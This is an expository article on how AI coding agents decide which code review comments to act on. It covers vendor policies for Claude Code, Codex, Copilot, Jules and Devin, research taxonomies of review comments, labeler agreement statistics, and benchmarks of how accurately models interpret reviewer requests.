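# Which Code Review Comments an AI Agent Can Act On Without Asking

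## Review comments and what an agent can do with them

In code review, other developers read a change to a program before the change joins the team's shared code. Reviewers look for defects, enforce coding standards, teach newer colleagues and spread knowledge of how the system fits together, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026). In the 1970s, a formal review meant a meeting with a trained moderator and a written checklist. Open-source contributors, who could not attend meetings, later reviewed each other's work over mailing lists. GitHub, a code-hosting site launched in 2008, popularized the pull request, which is now the usual form of review.

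A pull request is a change to a codebase that its author proposes so that others can review it before someone merges it into the shared code. Until then, the change sits on a branch, a separate line of work where edits affect nobody else. The author makes edits in batches, called commits, and uploads ("pushes") them to the branch. A review comment is a remark that a reviewer attaches to the pull request, usually to particular lines. The comment and its replies form a thread, which someone can mark as resolved.

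A coding agent may now have to respond to review comments. This is an AI system that can read a repository (a project's files and their history), edit code, run tests and push changes with little supervision. For each comment, the agent must decide whether to change the code, reply, or ask someone first.

Some evidence suggests that review goes less smoothly when agents take part. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on agent-written code than on human-written code. The pull request was rejected 7.1% to 25.8% of the time when an agent made the last comment in a conversation, compared with 0.9% to 7.8% when a person did. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to incorporate feedback without human help. They may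 be right, but people also stop replying to pull requests they have given up on, which leaves the agent's comment last however it handled the feedback. Only 2.3% of the conversations began with a person reviewing an agent's code. In nearly all the rest, people or agents were reviewing code that people wrote.

### One pull request, five comments

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add discount codes to the checkout. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request of about a hundred lines. A colleague of the developer reviews it and leaves five comments:

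1. On a message that shoppers see: "Typo," with a replacement line that spells "recieve" as "receive."
2. On the function that spreads a discount over the items in a cart: "This crashes when the cart is empty."
3. On the code that checks whether a discount has expired: "This belongs in another module."
4. On a deleted line that rounded prices to the nearest cent: "Why delete this?"
5. On a few lines that parse dates: "For next time, we have a helper for this."

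A module is a file or group of files with one job, and a helper is a small function already written for reuse. The typo comment contains a "suggested change", which GitHub's *Giving reviews* describes as replacement code that the reviewer writes in the comment and the author can apply with one click.

The reviewer also submits a decision with the review, which on GitHub is to comment, approve, or request changes. Requesting changes means that the author should address the feedback before the merge. Because one decision covers the whole review, the agent still has to work out which of the five comments are blocking, meaning that the reviewer wants them dealt with before the merge. These surely include the crash but not the helper comment. Google's *How to write code review comments* advises reviewers to label minor, optional and purely informative comments, because authors may otherwise take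 every comment as mandatory. "For next time" serves as such a label here, if the agent reads it that way. The comments differ in subject (what they are about) and purpose (what the reviewer wants to achieve), and researchers have built taxonomies for each.

Four parties have a stake in the response: the user, the reviewer, the agent, and the other maintainers. The user is the person the agent works for, here the developer who asked for discount codes, and is responsible for the pull request. The reviewer wrote the comments. The user and reviewer are sometimes the same person, but in this example they are two people who may want different things. The other maintainers look after parts of the codebase that the change might touch. Google formally separates some of these roles. One engineer checks that a change is correct and comprehensible, and an owner of that part of the code separately approves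 it as appropriate there. A reviewer who writes "this belongs in another module" may be proposing to put code in a module that somebody else owns.

### The moves open to an agent

For each comment the agent can make one of seven moves, or combine several:

- edit the code and push the result;
- edit and flag, which means pushing the change and stating the assumption behind it, so that a person knows where to look;
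- offer a patch without applying it;
- reply in words;
- ask the reviewer what the comment meant;
- ask the user what to do;
- leave the comment alone.

Declining a comment is a normal outcome of review. Since August 2026, GitHub has let people record why they closed a comment from its automated reviewer, and two of the three reasons, "Won't fix" and "Incorrect," involve no edit (GitHub, 2026). How sure an agent should be before it edits depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause compared with asking a question.

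### Four conditions for a safe move

"Safe" here means four things, any of which can be true without the others: the agent has understood the comment as the reviewer meant it, the resulting code is correct, the person who asked has the authority to direct the change, and someone can see and undo any mistake.

If the agent responds to the helper comment by immediately swapping the reviewer's helper into the pull request, the edit is a misreading, an action based on an interpretation of the comment that the reviewer did not intend. The reviewer wanted nothing done now and has extra lines to check before the merge. This is true even if the new code works, the tests pass, the reviewer is a colleague entitled to ask for changes, and one command reverses the edit.

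The reviewer who reported the crash clearly wants the program to stop crashing, but the agent could stop the crash in two different places in the code. It could make the function return a discount of zero for an empty cart, or make the checkout refuse an empty cart before the function runs. If empty carts should never reach the function, returning zero hides the bug that let one through. The agent can't tell from the existing tests which fix is right unless one of them already specifies what should happen with an empty cart.

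The module comment can go wrong in the opposite way. The agent moves the expiry check into the pricing module and every test passes, but the reviewer meant the promotions module. Tests check a program's behavior, which moving a function between files should not change, so passing them is no evidence that the agent picked the right module. Even if it did, that module's maintainer may object to the move.

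A commenter's authority matters even for a typo fix, because anyone with read access to a repository can comment on its pull requests. On a public repository, that is almost anyone with an account. A stranger's spelling correction does no harm, but an agent that applies every change strangers suggest effectively gives them control of the branch.

If a reviewer asks "Why delete this?" and only wants to know the reason, an agent that restores the line has misread the comment. Replying in words is often the cautious choice, but the agent may give a plausible reason that the user never had. A reply could also set off a deployment, because some repositories run automation that comments trigger, as Anthropic warns in *Use Claude Code on the web*, the guide to the hosted version of its coding agent. A deployment is harder to reverse than a bad reply, which anyone can follow up with a correction.

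### The rules that vendors publish

Anthropic has a rule for auto-fix, a setting in which Claude Code watches a pull request and responds to review comments and failed checks. If Claude is confident in a fix and the fix does not conflict with earlier instructions, Claude pushes the change and explains it in the session, the user's conversation with the agent. If a comment could be read in several ways or involves something "architecturally significant," Claude asks the user before acting. If an event is a duplicate or needs no change, Claude notes that in the session.

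The typo and module comments fit this scheme well. Claude would push the spelling correction and ask about the move. It would presumably note the helper comment in the session and carry on, but the reviewer would not normally see that note. "Why delete this?" fits badly because it may need an answer but no code change. Anthropic does say that Claude may reply in review threads under the user's name, with a label saying the agent wrote the reply.

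OpenAI's *babysit-pr*, a file of instructions for its agent Codex to follow while monitoring a pull request, covers that case explicitly. Codex edits and pushes when a comment is "actionable and correct," and it stops and reports to the user when a reviewer's request is unclear. It may not reply to a human reviewer until the user has confirmed the exact wording, so for the deletion question, Codex would draft an answer and hand it to the user. It may resolve threads that the user or OpenAI's review bot opened, but not those of other people. Under an earlier version, *Codex babysit-pr*, the agent replied on its own to comments it disagreed with and marked threads as resolved after pushing a fix. OpenAI has since restricted what the agent may say to other people but left its freedom to edit much the same.

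Both companies send an unclear comment to the user, whereas Google's advice to human authors is to ask the reviewer. Google's *How to handle reviewer comments* says that an author who can't tell whether the reviewer is correct probably needs the reviewer to clarify, and the Google Testing Blog tells authors not to make a change whose reasoning they don't understand until they have sought out the reviewer. In the case of the module comment, the user can decide whether the expiry check should move, but only the reviewer knows which module they meant. Asking the user keeps the agent from bothering colleagues in the user's name, but a user who doesn't know the answer has to relay the question to the reviewer.

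GitHub's agent, Copilot, used to consider each comment from someone with write access (permission to change the repository) and decide whether to start work. In response to user feedback, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent* (2025) that Copilot would act only when someone with write access mentioned @copilot in a comment. People could then leave notes without Copilot treating them as commands. Under this rule, none of the five comments would start work as written. Teams can make exceptions by setting up automations that start when a comment contains text they chose in advance, as GitHub describes in *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026).

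Other products also leave the choice of comment to a person. In its mobile app, GitHub (2026) added a "Fix with Copilot" button to individual comments from its automated reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, a user can write "@codex fix the P1 issue" under a review, where P1 is a priority grade, and Codex can push a fix if it has permission. In another set of instructions from OpenAI, the agent numbers the comments, summarizes what each fix would take and asks the user which ones to address.

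Google's agent Jules, by contrast, acts on comments without being mentioned unless users set it to wait for a mention. According to Google's *Jules Acts on PR Feedback* (2025), it marks every comment as read with an eyes emoji, then pushes a commit with the requested changes. Cognition's agent Devin also responds automatically to people's comments on the pull requests it is working on, according to Cognition's *Devin GitHub integration*. It ignores most comments from bots unless an administrator allows them, because, as Cognition notes, a review bot and an agent can keep answering each other indefinitely.

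Requiring a mention shows that the commenter wants work done, and adding a check on write access shows whether they may ask for it. A mention doesn't make the request clearer, so "@copilot this belongs in another module" is as vague as it would be without the tag. OpenAI's *babysit-pr* also filters comments by authority, by default showing Codex only those from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, the user, and approved bots. Cognition offers an optional setting that passes on comments only from people with access to the Devin session. Anthropic mentions no comparable limit in its description of auto-fix.

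GitHub has traded some ease of undoing mistakes for convenience. In October 2025, mentioning @copilot on a person's pull request led Copilot to offer its changes in a second pull request, leaving the original untouched until its author merged them (GitHub, 2025). Since GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), Copilot has pushed directly to the existing branch unless someone asks for a separate pull request. By default, a person must still approve automated workflows, which may have access to secrets such as passwords, before they run on Copilot's changes, according to GitHub.

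None of these rules defines what counts as clear. Anthropic gives no confidence threshold or worked examples, and almost any comment "could be interpreted multiple ways" if that phrase is taken literally. It is also uncertain whether the request or the repair has to be clear. The crash report is a clear request with two possible repairs, while the helper comment has an obvious edit that the reviewer did not ask for. OpenAI's "actionable and correct" standard has the same gap. In both cases the agent judges its own certainty, so the rule works only as well as the agent recognizes when it might be wrong.

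CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, comes closest to a definition that a program could check. Its command for fixing comments acts only on CodeRabbit's own unresolved comments that include structured instructions for the fix. None of the five comments qualifies, not even the one about the typo, because a person wrote them.

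## Sorting comments by subject and by purpose

Long before agents could read code review comments, researchers sorted them by subject, mostly to learn what code review is good for. Their categories show what kinds of comments an agent should expect, but are less useful for deciding how to respond.

### What reviewers comment on

Many later studies build on the division between functional and evolvability defects in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009). In that study, a functional defect is one that may cause the system to fail when the code runs, while an evolvability defect makes the code less compliant with standards, more error-prone, or harder to modify, extend or understand. Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software and collected the defect logs of 23 student reviews. The company's reviewers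 raised 388 defects and the students 371. Excluding complaints that turned out to be mistaken, evolvability defects made up 77% of the company's total and 85% of the students'.

Functional defects include faulty logic, missing checks on values, mishandled memory or files, and wrong calls to other parts of the software. Evolvability defects concern documentation, visual representation (such as indentation and blank lines) or structure. At the company, structure accounted for 55% of evolvability defects and visual representation for about 10%. Some structural defects need a different solution, while others only require reorganizing existing code. Mäntylä and Lassenius's example of reorganizing is moving functionality to another module, which is what the reviewer in the checkout example wants done with the expiry check.

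*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) counted edits instead of complaints. Of more than 30 open-source projects considered that claimed to review every change, only two did. These were ConQAT, a software quality monitoring toolkit, and GROMACS, a molecular simulation program. Of the more than 1,400 edits classified, about 75% concerned evolvability and 25% changed what the program did. The evolvability share ranged from 69% in GROMACS to 81% in one of two ConQAT samples. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021), which covers 139 papers, also concludes that most problems fixed in review concern evolvability.

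A count of edits leaves out comments that led to no edit. Beller and colleagues found that authors and reviewers together dropped 7% to 35% of review suggestions, depending on the sample. They also found that 10% to 22% of the edits were not prompted by a written comment. At ConQAT, authors almost always made these edits on their own initiative.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) classified review comments at Microsoft, whether or not they led to an edit. They printed 570 comments from 200 threads on cards and sorted them into nine categories, which they developed as they went. Code improvements, such as removing unused code or making it more readable, came first with 29%. Comments about understanding, in which reviewers asked why the author had made a change and authors explained, came second. Defects came fourth with 14%, and most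 were small errors of logic, although 44% of the 873 programmers surveyed gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only threads with at least two comments, which excludes a typo report that the author fixed without replying. They also counted the replies, so conversation probably makes up more of their sample than of review in general.

Turzo and Bosu (2023) put complaints and conversation into one scheme. They labeled comments from Nova, part of the OpenStack cloud-computing software. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification*, list the scheme's 17 categories and count how many of 1,828 comments fall into each. Added up by group, the counts give:

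| Group | Share of comments | Largest category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring (improving code without changing what it does) | 33% | Suggesting a different solution, 11% |
| Discussion | 24% | Questions, 15% |
| Documentation | 21% | (a single category) |
| Functional | 13% | Missing or faulty validation of values, 5% |
| False positive | 9% | (a single category) |

*Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2023) reports that Turzo and Bosu also surveyed developers about which comments they find useful and received 160 usable answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, comments on missing or wrongly implemented functionality rated highest, at 4.38, but made up under 1% of the comments, while remarks on visual representation rated lowest, at 2.92. An agent could use such ratings to decide which comments to handle first, but not how to handle them.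 For example, suggestions of a different solution scored 4.00 and questions 3.99, but a suggestion may require rewriting the code, while a question may need only a one-sentence reply.

The blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* quotes a study that used a finer scheme, sorting defects from seven open-source projects into 116 types. The researchers judged that tools could accurately detect 38% of the defects.

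### What reviewers write on agents' pull requests

All of those studies looked at code written by people. For code written by agents, the largest count comes from Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*. They collected 19,450 comments on 3,177 pull requests by five agents: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Topic-modeling software grouped the comments by vocabulary, and with ChatGPT's help the researchers merged the groups into 12 themes. A small open model, Gemma 3 12B, then assigned each comment to a theme. It produced usable labels for 19,007 of them:

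| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Core implementation: correctness, logic, new features | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and removing redundant code | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or rejecting a change | 10% |
| Tests | over 5% |
| Dependencies, modules and imports | 3.3% |
| Security | 2.9% |
| Build and configuration | 2.5% |

Performance, automated workflows and command-line tools make up the small remainder.

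The 38.5% isn't comparable to the 13% for functional comments at Nova, so the difference doesn't show that agents write buggier code. The core implementation theme also includes comments on new features and on the general approach, many of which Turzo and Bosu would classify as refactoring. The scheme has no theme for questions or praise, so the model had to put "Why delete this?" somewhere else, perhaps under undoing a change. Haider and Zimmermann mention no step that removes comments by review bots, so bots may have written some of the comments they counted.

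Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, excluded bots and hand-labeled 340 comments from agent pull requests that developers had accepted. Half the comments were by core developers, the fifth with the most experience writing and reviewing pull requests in their project, and half were by peripheral developers. Evolvability accounted for 52.8% of the core developers' comments and 59.3% of the peripheral developers', functional issues for 24.9% and 18.3%, and discussion for 14.7% and 13.5%. The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant.

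These figures look much like those for human-written code. The discussion share is probably too low, because Cynthia and colleagues discarded acknowledgments and short conversational replies before sampling. They also kept only comments by developers who worked with agents themselves. Some of them may have been reviewing work they had assigned, and people may write more bluntly when instructing their own agent than when reviewing a colleague's code.

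### Why the subject does not settle the response

The two projects that Beller and colleagues studied had a similar mix of subjects, but authors acted on 91% to 93% of suggestions in ConQAT and 65% in GROMACS. If the subject decided what happened to a comment, the two rates should have been closer. The comparison is rough, because the mix covers only the edits that authors made, and the dropped suggestions may have had other subjects. Even so, an agent that learned from ConQAT to apply nearly every suggestion would have made many unwanted edits in GROMACS.

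Studies also disagree about which subject a comment belongs to. A request to rename a variable counts as documentation for Mäntylä and Lassenius, refactoring for Turzo and Bosu, and style for Haider and Zimmermann. A team that lets its agent "fix documentation comments" without asking has therefore permitted renaming under the first scheme but not the other two. The typo in the checkout example is also hard to classify. Haider and Zimmermann list "typo" among the keywords for documentation, while Turzo and Bosu have a separate category for changes to messages that a program displays. This disagreement doesn't matter for the typo, the easiest of the five comments, because the reviewer has supplied the replacement line.

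The agent first needs to know the comment's purpose. A reviewer may want a change, an answer, a discussion in which the author considers the reviewer's view and may disagree, or no action for now. The table shows how these four purposes combine with four subjects. Comments in quotation marks are real, and the others are realistic ones made up for the checkout example.

| | Wants a change | Wants an answer | Wants a discussion | Wants nothing now |
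|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | This crashes when the cart is empty. | Could a double click charge the shopper twice? I haven't checked. | Two shoppers could redeem the last code at the same moment. How much do we care? | The old coupon page rounds wrongly too. I've opened a ticket for that. |
| **Design** | "Use GetIncludedPlatforms instead of GetAllPlatforms in all cases in this file." | Does anything else call this function? | I'm not sure discounts belong in the cart at all. Thoughts? | For next time, we have a helper for this. |
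| **Style** | "Nit: prefer parens over backslash" | Is the double blank line deliberate? | "IMO a simple dot will look better in those messages than a semicolon." | The formatter will fix this spacing when we merge. |
| **Documentation** | Say in the README that codes are case-sensitive. | Does "expired" here include the last day? | Should these rules live in the README or on the wiki? | Good explanation. This always confused me. |

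Cynthia and colleagues quote the comment about platforms, and Nguyen and colleagues quote the one about parentheses. The semicolon comment comes from *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024). Each comment's place in the table is based only on its wording, and the reviewer may have meant something else.

Comments in the same row share a subject but call for different responses. In the defect row, the agent should repair the crash, investigate the double click before changing any code, and leave the coupon page alone. In the style row, the reviewer uses "Nit" to mark the remark about parentheses as minor but still says what to do. With "IMO", the reviewer expresses a preference that the author may decline.

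Real comments often fit two cells. One reviewer quoted by Lin and colleagues pointed out that a line would crash if it received a null value, then asked, "Is it OK not to test new value's nullity here?" This could be a polite order to add the test, or a real question, to which the author might answer that no other part of the program ever passes a null value. Another reviewer wrote, "I am a little confused about the name of BytesRate and RollingBytesRate." The author could explain the names in the thread, but choosing better ones would also help later readers of the code.

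Even when the agent knows what the reviewer wants, the comment's subject affects how the agent can check its work. A test can confirm that an empty cart no longer causes a crash, and a formatter can fix most spacing. Subject is also some evidence of purpose. Reviewers rarely request anything when they praise code, and they usually want an edit when they mention indentation. An agent can start with a guess based on these patterns and revise it if the comment's wording suggests a different purpose.

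### How to label a comment

Most published schemes give each comment one label, even when it does two things. Under Turzo and Bosu's scheme, for example, the null-value comment has to be either a question or a validation defect. An agent can instead give each comment a subject label and a purpose label, or several such pairs if the comment makes several points.

Suppose the reviewer of the checkout code writes, "Rounding down loses a cent on odd totals. Also, why a list here? If it stays, call it `shares`." The agent could label this as follows.

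1. **Read the surroundings.** The agent reads the lines the comment is attached to, the rest of the thread and any later commits. People who label comments for research need this context too. Bacchelli and Bird printed the whole thread on every card, and Turzo and Bosu's labelers read the code and the discussion.
2. **Split the comment into points.** A point is anything the reviewer could be satisfied about separately. This comment has three: the lost cent, the reason for the list, and the name.
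3. **Label the purpose of each point.** The agent completes the sentence "The reviewer will be satisfied when..." For the lost cent the ending is "the totals add up," so the reviewer wants a change. For the list it is "I know the reason," so the reviewer wants an answer. If two endings fit equally well, the agent records both.
4. **Label the subject of each point.** The agent asks whether the problem could make the program behave wrongly. If so, the subject is a defect. Otherwise it is design, style or documentation. The lost cent is a defect, the list is design and the name is style.
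5. **Note conditions and urgency.** "If it stays" makes the new name depend on what happens to the list. Words such as "nit" or "for next time" suggest that a point is non-blocking.
6. **Check whether the reviewer is right.** The agent runs the code on an odd total. If no cent goes missing, the purpose and subject stay the same, but the agent should reply with the evidence instead of editing.

The agent can now fix the rounding, explain the list and wait to apply the new name until the reviewer responds to the explanation. With a single label for the whole comment, it would probably have fixed the rounding and missed the rest.

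Two of these steps depart from the research schemes. Turzo and Bosu treat "false positive" as a separate category, alongside others such as documentation. That works for a researcher who knows how the discussion ended, but an agent cannot tell from the wording alone whether a complaint, such as a crash report, is mistaken.

The other departure concerns ties. When Mäntylä and Lassenius could not decide between functional and evolvability, they chose functional, and so did Beller and colleagues when an edit could count as either. An agent can copy this rule for subjects, since the worst result is usually an unnecessary test. No equally safe default exists for purpose. If the agent treats every doubtful comment as a request for a change, it makes edits nobody wanted, and if it treats every one as a question, it replies with explanations when it was told to change the code. Recording both readings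 at least lets the agent take the doubt into account when it decides what to do.

### How well models assign the labels

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could sort the Nova comments into the 17 categories without training examples. They gave each model the category names and definitions and asked it to choose one for each comment, with or without the code being discussed. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, matched the human labelers on 48% of comments when it saw only the comment and 46% when it also saw the code. Always choosing the most common category would have matched them on 21%. The model matched them on 55% when it had to choose only among the five broad groups.

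Performance varied widely between categories, which the average does not show. A rule such as "edit without asking if the comment is about formatting" depends on precision, the share of comments the model puts in a category that belong there. With the code included, Llama's precision was 80% for visual representation, 76% for naming, 44% for documentation and 7% for functional defects. The last figure is unreliable because the data contained only 12 such comments, but the model also missed 85% of the 90 comments about validation.

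Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a review tool could hide the comments developers find least useful, such as praise and formatting remarks, until the author has time for them. This would be risky for an agent, because only 65% of the comments Llama labeled as praise were actually praise, and some of the others may have been requests.

These results understate what current agents can do. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. The test also withheld information that an agent would have. One hard case from Nguyen and colleagues is the comment "We should have already set it in the API before we hit this." The reviewer could be pointing out a redundant line here or a missing one elsewhere. Which one it is depends on code outside the excerpt, which an agent working in the repository can open.

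Gemma 3 12B, a far smaller model than Llama 3.1 405B, scored much higher in Haider and Zimmermann's study, matching the human label on 78.6% of 571 comments. The higher score doesn't show that Gemma is better at classifying comments, because it chose from 12 themes instead of 17 categories, and one theme covered well over a third of the full set. One author also did most of the human labeling, so the score largely measures how often the model agreed with one person.

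Both experiments tested sorting by subject, or by a mixture of subject and purpose. Lin and colleagues describe a system by Yang and colleagues (2023) that comes closer to sorting by purpose. It judges separately whether a comment expresses emotion, asks a question, evaluates the code or suggests something, so one comment can be both a question and a suggestion, as the null-value comment arguably is. But these labels describe how a comment is phrased. If a reviewer phrases an order as a question, the label "question" is correct, but the agent can't tell from it that the reviewer expects an edit.

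### How often people agree on the labels

Stronger models will not remove every error, because the people who supply the correct answers disagree with one another. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two labelers would get by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

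| Study | What two people labeled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Type of evolvability defect | 0.79 |
| Beller and colleagues | Detailed type of edit | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Beller and colleagues | Evolvability or functional | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Turzo and Bosu | Category of comment | 0.68 |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Category of comment, first attempt | 0.71 |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Category of comment, after discussing disagreements | 0.83 |

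Turzo and Bosu's 0.68 corresponds to observed agreement of about 72%. If both labelers used the categories about as often as the final counts suggest, they would agree by chance on roughly 11% of comments, which gives 0.11 + 0.68 × 0.89, or about 0.72. So if a team gave each of the 17 categories its own response, two careful people following the rule would respond differently to more than a quarter of comments. A model that classified comments as well as either person would disagree with them about as often. A score far above 72% against one person's labels could mean that the model had learned that person's habits.

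Many of these disagreements would do no harm. For example, people may disagree about whether a comment is about "solution approach" or "code organization," but this doesn't matter if the agent must ask before acting on either. A team can therefore merge categories that lead to the same response. Mäntylä and Lassenius similarly combined defects in assigning values with defects in handling data, partly because earlier research had found that reviewers often confused the two.

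Merging classes helps less if people also disagree about which of the remaining classes applies. Beller and colleagues' labelers did not reliably agree more when using two broad classes than when using the detailed ones. Assuming that both labelers classified about three-quarters of the edits as evolvability, a kappa of 0.5 to 0.8 means that they disagreed on 7% to 19% of them. If an agent may edit without asking unless a comment concerns the program's behavior, those are the cases in which one person would let the agent proceed and the other would stop it.

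Written conventions seem to help more. Cynthia and colleagues' two labelers had an agreement score of 0.71 on 40 trial comments. After they discussed their disagreements and refined the labels, they labeled the same comments again and reached 0.85. In their final round of separate labeling, they scored 0.83. Before a team ties permissions to labels, it could have two people label a few dozen of its past comments and write down how they settled each dispute.

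None of these figures measures agreement about purpose. Turzo and Bosu came closest, reporting a kappa of 0.84 for whether a comment was useful, compared with 0.68 for its category. They counted a comment as useful if the code's author acknowledged the problem, made the change or kept the advice for later. Their labelers could look up what the author had done, but an agent has to judge the comment before anyone has responded.

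## How often software reads a review comment correctly

An agent that has found two possible readings of a comment still needs an estimate of how likely the better one is to be right. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers take review comments that led a developer to change the code and ask a model to produce each change without seeing the developer's version. The usual score is exact match, the share of comments for which the model writes the same code as the developer. This score is harsh because a different but equally good fix gets no credit.

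### Reading the comment, then writing the code

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Intention is All You Need*, built a system that works out what the reviewer wants before it writes any code. They first read 1,100 comments from 15 popular GitHub projects and sorted them into three categories:

- explicit code suggestions (13%), which contain the exact code to apply, as the typo comment in the checkout example does;
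- reversions (23%), which ask the author, openly or by implication, to undo the latest edit;
- general suggestions (64%), which cover everything else.

The system handles a new comment as follows:

1. A text search looks for the marker that GitHub puts around a suggested change. If it finds one, the comment is an explicit suggestion.
2. Otherwise, a language model compares the comment with the author's latest edit. If that edit deleted code, the model picks the closest of six paraphrases, such as "You still need this code." Five of the six count as reversions, including "Why delete this code?", so the system would treat the checkout reviewer's question as an order to restore the line.
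3. If the comment is not a reversion, a model fills in one of six templates, such as "Change word (...) to (...)", with details from the comment and the code.
4. The system makes the edit. For a reversion, a fixed rule undoes the latest edit without using a model. In the other cases a model writes the code, and further rules correct common slips, such as changes to neighboring lines when the template called for a one-line edit.

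Guo and colleagues tested the reading step on comments from CodeReviewer, a widely used collection of GitHub reviews. The best reader was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Category | Comments tested | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit code suggestion | 175 | 100% (assumed, because a rule finds them) |
| Reversion | 308 | 99% |
| General suggestion | 854 | 67% |
| All | 1,337 | 79% |

The 79% depends heavily on the two easy categories. GPT-4o misread a third of the general suggestions, which are the most common kind.

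When GPT-4o interpreted each comment before writing the code, its code matched the developer's for up to 66% of comments, compared with at most 57% when it wrote code directly from the comment. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 reached 68% using GPT-4o's interpretations. Guo and colleagues report the code results by category only as gains over the direct approach. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o gained 69 to 74 percentage points on reversions, 2 to 7 on explicit suggestions and 0 to 13 on general ones.

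The huge gain on reversions is weak evidence of how hard they are to understand, because in two of the three setups for the direct approach, the model was not given the author's latest edit and so could not know what code to restore. An agent in a repository can look that up. If GPT-4o got nearly all the explicit suggestions and reversions right, its overall score implies that it matched the developer's code on roughly half of the general suggestions, or just under. Some of its other edits were presumably acceptable too.

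Writing down an interpretation first can also make a model do worse. Under one type of prompt, CodeQwen, a small model, scored 12 points lower on general suggestions with its own interpretations than with none. With GPT-4o's interpretations, it scored the same as with none.

A written interpretation of a comment is useful for checking an edit, though. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether developers' edits did what reviewers had asked, including 663 edits that people had judged not to match the comment. GPT-4o wrongly passed 47% of those 663 when it was given only the comment, and 17% when it was given a statement of the reviewer's intention instead. With the statement, however, it also rejected more of the good edits (20%, up from 10%). An agent could run the same check on its own edit before pushing.

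### Wrong kind of change, wrong place, wrong solution

Exact match counts different misreadings of a comment as the same failure. Given "This crashes when the cart is empty", an agent might delete the crashing code when the reviewer wanted a check added, put the check in the discount function when it belongs in the checkout, or find the right function but return the wrong value.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeReviewQA*, separated them by turning 900 review comments into multiple-choice questions. The questions ask whether the reviewer wants code added, deleted or modified, which lines should change, and which of several edits the reviewer wants. Lin and colleagues put them to 72 open models, and a model got credit only if it chose correctly with the options in every possible order. These are the results for the two models that wrote the most matching code, using the harder version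 of the questions where there were two:

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the kind of change | 68% | 80% |
| Choose the place | 69% | 58% |
| Choose the solution | 77% | 91% |
| Write the developer's exact code | 50% | 49% |

Most models did worst at identifying which lines to change. Scores for choosing the right edit are higher than they would be in practice, because each question came with the correct answers to the earlier ones. Qwen chose the right edit 91% of the time after being told which lines to change, but an agent has to find those lines itself.

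Larger models were much better at finding where to make a change but hardly better at choosing the kind of change. One model with only 3 billion parameters scored 79% on the second task. Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key, which records what the developer did. In one case, the reviewer would "prefer to write these out as literals", meaning a list of Python versions, unless the list could come from a configuration file that updates itself. The developer wrote out the list, so that became the correct answer, although an agent that used the configuration file would also have followed the comment.

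Llama failed at least one of the questions on 77% of the comments for which its code did not match the developer's. It failed most often on the place (46%), followed by the kind of change (37%) and the solution (33%). Misreading probably causes many of the bad edits, but the 77% overstates how many, because Llama also failed at least one question on 49% of the comments for which its code did match. Lin and colleagues suspect that it had memorized some of the matching code during training. The strict scoring may be another reason for the 49%.

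### Why Meta's success rate fell from 68% to 20%

Meta's MetaMateCR system responds to a review comment by writing a patch (a set of proposed edits) and offering it to the author of the change. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes how Meta built the system and what happened when it tested the system on its own engineers.

Meta began with 5,000 past review comments, each paired with the edit that followed. Two experts checked whether the comment required a code change, whether it gave clear instructions for the fix, and whether the edit accurately addressed it. About 2,900 pairs passed. Over 14 weeks, contract workers used the same checks to expand the collection to 18,000 pairs. A small model trained on their decisions then selected another 46,000 in less than a day. Meta trained a version of Llama on the resulting 64,000 pairs and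 tested it on 206 others that senior engineers had vetted in the same way. The model matched the developer's code for 68% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-4o.

In February 2025 Meta released the trained model to all the engineers whose code the system covered. Over the next month, authors applied a patch for only 19.7% of the comments that the system had judged actionable.

At the reported rates, about 31 of every 100 comments judged actionable never led to a patch that the author saw, mostly because Meta hides patches that fail to build or fail automated checks unless the reviewer approves them. Authors saw patches for the other 69 and applied about 20.

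The live comments were also harder. Experts had removed unclear comments from the test set, whereas in live use GPT-4o classified comments as actionable or not. In a trial on 240 labeled comments, 19% of those it classified as actionable were not.

Authors did not apply 49 of the patches they were shown. They may have disagreed with the reviewer, preferred their own fix or never looked at the patch, among other reasons. Meta also misses patches that authors pasted in and then reworked, because it cannot recognize them.

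The 68% measures how often the software reproduced a known good edit in response to a clear request, and the 19.7% measures how often authors accepted its help. Neither figure is the probability that the software understood a comment. An author may even apply a patch the reviewer did not want.

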